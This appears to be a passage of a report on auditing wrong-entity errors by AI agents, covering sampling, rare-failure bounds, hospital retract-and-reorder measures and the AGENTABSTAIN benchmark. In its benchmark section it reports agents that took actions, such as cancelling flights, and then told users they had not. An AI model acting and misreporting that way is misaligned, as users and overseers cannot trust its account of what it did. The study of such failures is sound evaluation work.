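Lam and colleagues, whose two measures of ambiguity appeared earlier, tested a more detailed version of this design on the same 50,000 records. They knew whether each of the 478,307 candidate pairs was a true match. They divided the pairs into ten score bands, then subdivided them by which fields agreed, gender and how ambiguous the records were. One design required checking 22.9 percent of the pairs. The other reduced this to 7.2 percent by relaxing every margin by the same factor. The table shows how far the estimated share of true matches was from the real one, averaged over five simulated reviews.

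| Band | True matches | Error with 22.9% checked | Error with 7.2% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest scores | 0.2% | 1.1 points | 3.5 points |
| Fifth band | 27.0% | 11.4 points | 23.3 points |
| Sixth band | 71.3% | 4.6 points | 10.5 points |
| Eighth band | 89.2% | 0.7 points | 1.1 points |
| Highest scores | 99.99% | 0.01 points | 0.01 points |
| All pairs | 47.9% | 4.2 points | 9.3 points |

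Cutting the review by two thirds made the estimates only slightly worse for the top bands but nearly useless for the middle bands. The smaller sample also reflected the mix of field patterns and genders less well, though it kept about the right share of ambiguous records.

The overall errors are too large to be due to chance. A sample of 109,479 pairs should give an error of a fraction of a percentage point, but the error was about 4.2 points in all five reviews. This suggests a bias somewhere in the procedure, although the paper describes its estimates as unbiased. Before relying on such a design, an operator should test the whole calculation on requests whose answers are known.

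The scores were also far off in the middle of the range, where pairs in the sixth band had an average match probability of 0.02, but 71 percent of them were matches. Because the sample sizes depended on those probabilities, a large group in that band got roughly a quarter of the checks it needed. Where nobody has checked the scores, planning with $p$ at 0.5 is safer because it gives the largest sample.

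These reviews also assumed that every check gave the right answer, whereas real reviewers disagree, as they did over the Lao health records.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose an operator checks 300 actions and finds no mistake. If the agent errs with probability $p$ on each independent trial, the chance of $n$ trials without an error is $(1-p)^n$. The upper 95 percent bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

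$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 300 trials the bound is 0.99 percent. The agent may never make a mistake, or it may make one in every 101 actions.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this to tests for harmful output. Ruling out a rate of 1 percent takes 299 trials without a mistake, and ruling out 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, a test of 520 trials would find no mistakes 59 percent of the time. After a single mistake, the operator needs about 4,740 trials in total to show a rate below 1 in 1,000.

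Comparing two versions of an agent is harder still. By Kaur's calculation, an operator needs 3,679 trials of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. If neither version makes an error in testing, the operator can't tell which is safer. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes this situation for two language models, where 2,000 runs of each typically produced no failure. The paper proposes altering the model so that the failure becomes common, measuring the failure rate there, and using the result to estimate the original rate.

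An operator can get a similar benefit by testing the agent on harder requests. If 2 percent of requests are ambiguous, an error rate of 5 percent on those adds 1 in 1,000 to the overall rate. Ruling out that 5 percent rate takes only 59 clean trials on ambiguous requests. These trials don't cover the other 98 percent of requests. An error rate of 1 in 1,000 there would roughly double the total, and ruling it out would take about 3,000 clean trials.

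The trials also have to resemble real use. Kaur notes that finding no errors on one set of inputs puts no limit on the error rate for another set, unless something links the two. An agent that makes no errors in three thousand trials with one Alex in the address book may still often pick the wrong person when there are two. Kaur also recommends trying the test on a model known to have the fault. For an agent, the operator could run the test on a version that always picks the first search result, and if that version passes, the test is too easy.

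### Why repeated runs count for less

The bound of $3/n$ assumes independent trials. If an agent runs the same task ten times, the later runs mostly repeat what the first one showed. Statisticians allow for this with the *design effect*. For $m$ runs per task whose results have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective number of trials is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

If the correlation between runs of the same task is 0, each run counts as a separate observation, and if it is 1, all the runs of a task count as one. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention in their answers, collected 2,400 answers, 20 for each prompt, and found a correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt. The 2,400 answers therefore carried about as much information as 407 independent ones.

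Agents' results can be more strongly correlated than that. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran most of their agents 64 times on each question in two benchmarks and found correlations from 0.30 to 0.77. They also show that a fixed total number of runs is best spread over as many different tasks as possible. If the variance in difficulty between tasks is five times the variance between repeated runs of one task, running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68 percent lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each.

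This changes how to read the gate experiment by Suresh Babu and Indukuri, in which five models each attempted 60 tasks and none of the 300 runs produced a wrong-entity action. If the runs were independent, the upper bound on the error rate for such tasks would be 1 percent. If the five runs on each task had a correlation of 0.5, the 300 runs would count as 100 trials and the bound would be 3 percent. With a correlation of 1, it would be almost 5 percent. Kaur warns that using an effective sample size in this formula is only an approximation, but positive correlation certainly raises the bound.

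Live requests also come in clusters, and for an agent the natural cluster is the user. A thousand requests from ten users draw on only ten address books, and one user with four colleagues called Alex may account for most of the mistakes. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends computing standard errors by cluster for this reason.

### Orders withdrawn and re-entered

Sampling takes a lot of effort to find a few rare errors. Hospitals found them more easily in their own logs. The *retract-and-reorder* measure, also the source of the earlier figures on identity checks and photographs, counts cases in which a clinician places an order for one patient, withdraws it within 10 minutes, and places the same order for a different patient within the next 10 minutes. The most likely explanation is that the first patient was the wrong one.

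To validate the measure, Adelman and colleagues telephoned clinicians soon after such events. Of 223 events, 170 were wrong-patient orders, a *positive predictive value* of 76.2 percent. *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry* (Garrod, Fox and Rutter, 2023) cites another study that found 66.7 percent. Some false alarms were coincidences, as when a clinician cancelled a duplicate order and then ordered the same thing for the next patient.

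Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026) report in *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* that, in the interviews, interruptions explained 80.6 percent of the errors. Clinicians clicking on the name next to the right one in a list, which many people had assumed was the cause, explained 10.6 percent.

The measure detects far more errors than people report. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Do electronic health records cause patient mixups* contrasts an average of nine voluntary reports per hospital per year with more than 5,000 events the measure detected at one large centre. People's labels for their own corrections are also unreliable. Some record systems let clinicians void an order and give a reason, but Garrod and colleagues cite a study in which the reason "wrong patient" was accurate only 48 percent of the time.

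Comparing error rates between hospitals requires care because studies use different denominators. The National Quality Forum's *Measure Worksheet 2723* divides the events by all orders examined. Salmasian and colleagues did the same in their study of photographs, but Rzewnicki and colleagues divided by ordering sessions, which can contain several orders. Garrod and colleagues found four ways of reporting the rate in 15 papers. When calculated per order, general rates ranged from 31.8 to 60.6 per 100,000 orders, and emergency department rates ranged from 142 to 202.

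### The 2026 extension and the blind spot

Spector and colleagues extend the idea to other mistakes. If the second order is for the same patient but a different drug, the first was probably for the wrong drug. If only the dose or frequency changes, that detail was probably wrong. In one hospital system in 2018, clinicians placed 21.4 million orders and withdrew 385,965 of them within 30 minutes. They re-entered 112,114 for the same patient with a changed detail, and 11,537 for another patient. The same-patient orders resemble an agent moving a meeting to the wrong time, while the orders re-entered for another patient resemble an agent acting on the wrong entity.

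The time limits involve a compromise. For changes of frequency, Spector and colleagues compared several windows using interviews.

| Withdrawn within | Re-entered within | Confirmed errors | Predictive value | Events found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2 minutes | 72 of 80 | 90% | 5,643 |
| 30 minutes | 10 minutes | 130 of 151 | 86% | 13,186 |

The longer window produces slightly more false alarms but detects more than twice as many events, so a trial of a preventive measure would need about 61,000 orders instead of 130,000.

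All these measures miss errors that nobody notices. If a clinician never realises that an order was for the wrong patient, they don't withdraw it, and it isn't counted. The count therefore covers near misses, which Spector and colleagues say can be up to 100 times as common as errors that reach the patient. They argue that both have the same causes, so a safeguard that prevents one should prevent the other.

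That argument works only if the share of errors people notice stays the same. Suppose an agent sends 100 emails to the wrong person in a month and users notice 60. After a redesign it sends 120, but users have stopped reading the confirmations and notice only 40 percent, or 48. The measure falls by a fifth even though errors have risen by a fifth. Hospitals can look for unnoticed errors in a second source. *Retrospective cohort study of wrong-patient imaging order errors* also counted incidents that the hospital had reported to New York State after giving radiation to the wrong patient.

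### A proposal for agent logs

An operator could build a similar measure for an agent. What follows is a proposal, adapted from the hospital method and untested on agents.

1. For every action, log the tool, its arguments, the record's identifier, the candidates and their scores, and whether the agent asked first.
2. Flag an event when someone reverses an action within 30 minutes and the same user's next action of that kind, within 10 minutes, has the same content but a different record.
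3. For actions that nobody can reverse, look for a repair instead. If an email to Kumar goes out again to Chen with the same text, and Kumar gets a note asking him to ignore it, the first message probably went to the wrong person.
4. Exclude bulk actions and ordinary repeats, such as sending one invitation to two people.
5. Contact a sample of the users within a few hours, ask what happened without suggesting an error, and compute the predictive value. Then adjust the time limits.
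6. Use the banded sample to estimate how many errors the log misses.

The last step is to estimate what share of mistakes the log misses. In the earlier example, the estimate from the sample was 150 mistakes in 10,000 actions. If the log flags 60 events in the same period and interviews confirm three quarters of them as mistakes, the log has caught 45, or 30 percent of the estimated total. The operator can repeat this comparison every few months and after every redesign to see whether that share has changed.

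The log would probably reveal a smaller share of an agent's errors than of a clinician's. Clinicians place the orders themselves and often see the patient's record again within minutes, while a user who has delegated a task may not look at the result at all. But an agent's log often includes the user's own account of what went wrong, such as "No, the other Alex", which identifies the error without an interview.

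### Testing both when to act and when to hold back

Before release, an operator has to rely on test cases, and a test made up only of ambiguous requests rewards an agent that never acts. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by pairing each case where the agent should hold back with one where it should act. The two cases share a simulated workplace and differ by one change to the request, the records or the tools. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both cases correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero, and one that chooses at random has an expected score of at most 25 percent.

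The benchmark has 263 pairs in 42 simulated environments, covering eight reasons to hold back, from missing details to failed tools. For tasks that change something, a program checks whether the agent made the critical tool call, and a language model judges whether the agent refuses or asks for clarification in its final message. The agent has to get both right. Stopping silently doesn't count as holding back, because the user wouldn't know that anything was unresolved.

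Liu and colleagues ran 17 models once on each task. On average, the models acted correctly in 80.6 percent of the cases where they should have acted and held back in 59.1 percent of those where they should not have. The best score for pairs was 59.5 percent.

| Model | Acted when it should | Held back when it should | Both cases of a pair right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
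| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |

The first two models have the same paired score for opposite reasons. An operator who is more worried about misdirected emails than needless questions would prefer the second model, and the first if the reverse were true. The separate rates are therefore worth publishing beside the paired score.

The category closest to an unclear referent is "ambiguous action". The best model got 53.3 percent of the pairs in this category right, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got only 33.3 percent. Each category has only 30 to 39 pairs, so a score of 50 percent could be off by 16 to 18 points in either direction.

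The pairing also exposed a failure that a simple success rate would miss. In 115 runs, or 2.6 percent of those where agents should have held back, they took the action and then told the user that they had not, or that they could not proceed. Seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. Such runs would look cautious to anyone who read only the final messages.

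These scores are for models that newer ones have since overtaken. In the reservation tests by Zhao and colleagues, the newest Claude and GPT models already told the two kinds of case apart. The design remains useful for harder cases. For an address book, an operator could use three versions of each request instead of two. The first has one Alex, so the agent should act. The second has Alex Chen and Alex Kumar, who fit equally well, so it should ask. The third has both contacts too, but a message from an hour ago makes it clear that the user means Chen, so the agent should act. Asking in the third version is over-asking, and an agent that has only learned to count matches will do it.

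### Errors that fall on some names more than others

An average can also hide that errors affect some people more often than others. Suppose 500 of an agent's 10,000 actions concern people whose names the user and the address book spell differently. The agent's overall error rate is 1 percent, but it gets 43 of those 500 actions wrong, or 8.6 percent, and 57 of the other 9,500, or 0.6 percent.

A uniform sample would probably miss this. If the operator checks 500 actions at random, only about 25 will concern the smaller group, and there is about a one in ten chance that those 25 will include no mistakes. For such audits, Lam and colleagues recommend setting a minimum number of checks for each group and adding extra checks for minorities. The arithmetic of rare errors applies to each group separately, so ruling out a 1 percent error rate for the smaller group takes 299 error-free checks within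 that group.

The type of error depends on the name. A common name brings up more candidates, so the agent asks more often and has more chances to pick the wrong one. Garrod and colleagues list similar surnames among the risk factors for wrong-patient orders. The search is more likely to miss a name with several spellings in Latin letters, such as "Yekaterina" and "Ekaterina", and the agent can then wrongly report that there is no match. If a name is misspelt, the search may find the right record but score it too low. An operator who compares only wrong-entity rates would overlook the extra questions caused by common names and the records missed because of variant spellings.

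Evidence from other fields suggests that such gaps can be large. Spector and colleagues report that wrong-patient orders were significantly more common in neonatal intensive care, where newborns often shared temporary first names, than in general children's wards. As described earlier, the Spanish payee checks had a similar gap for double surnames, and the South African linkage had one for women. None of these findings concerns an AI agent, so the size of an agent's gaps still has to be measured.

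Using one threshold for everyone doesn't guarantee equal error rates, so the operator needs a separate calibration table for each group, just as it does for clear and ambiguous requests. Even with good calibration, the agent will ask more questions about people with common names. Better evidence, such as a team name or a recent thread, can reduce those questions without raising the risk to the person named.

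An operator can test for such gaps before launch by taking requests with known answers and changing only the name. One copy of a request could use a name that three contacts share, another could transliterate the name differently, and a third could get one letter wrong. Since everything else stays the same, any difference in the results comes from the name. In the live audit, the operator can group actions by how many contacts share the name and by whether the user's spelling matches the one on file. Neither method requires a record of anyone's ethnicity.
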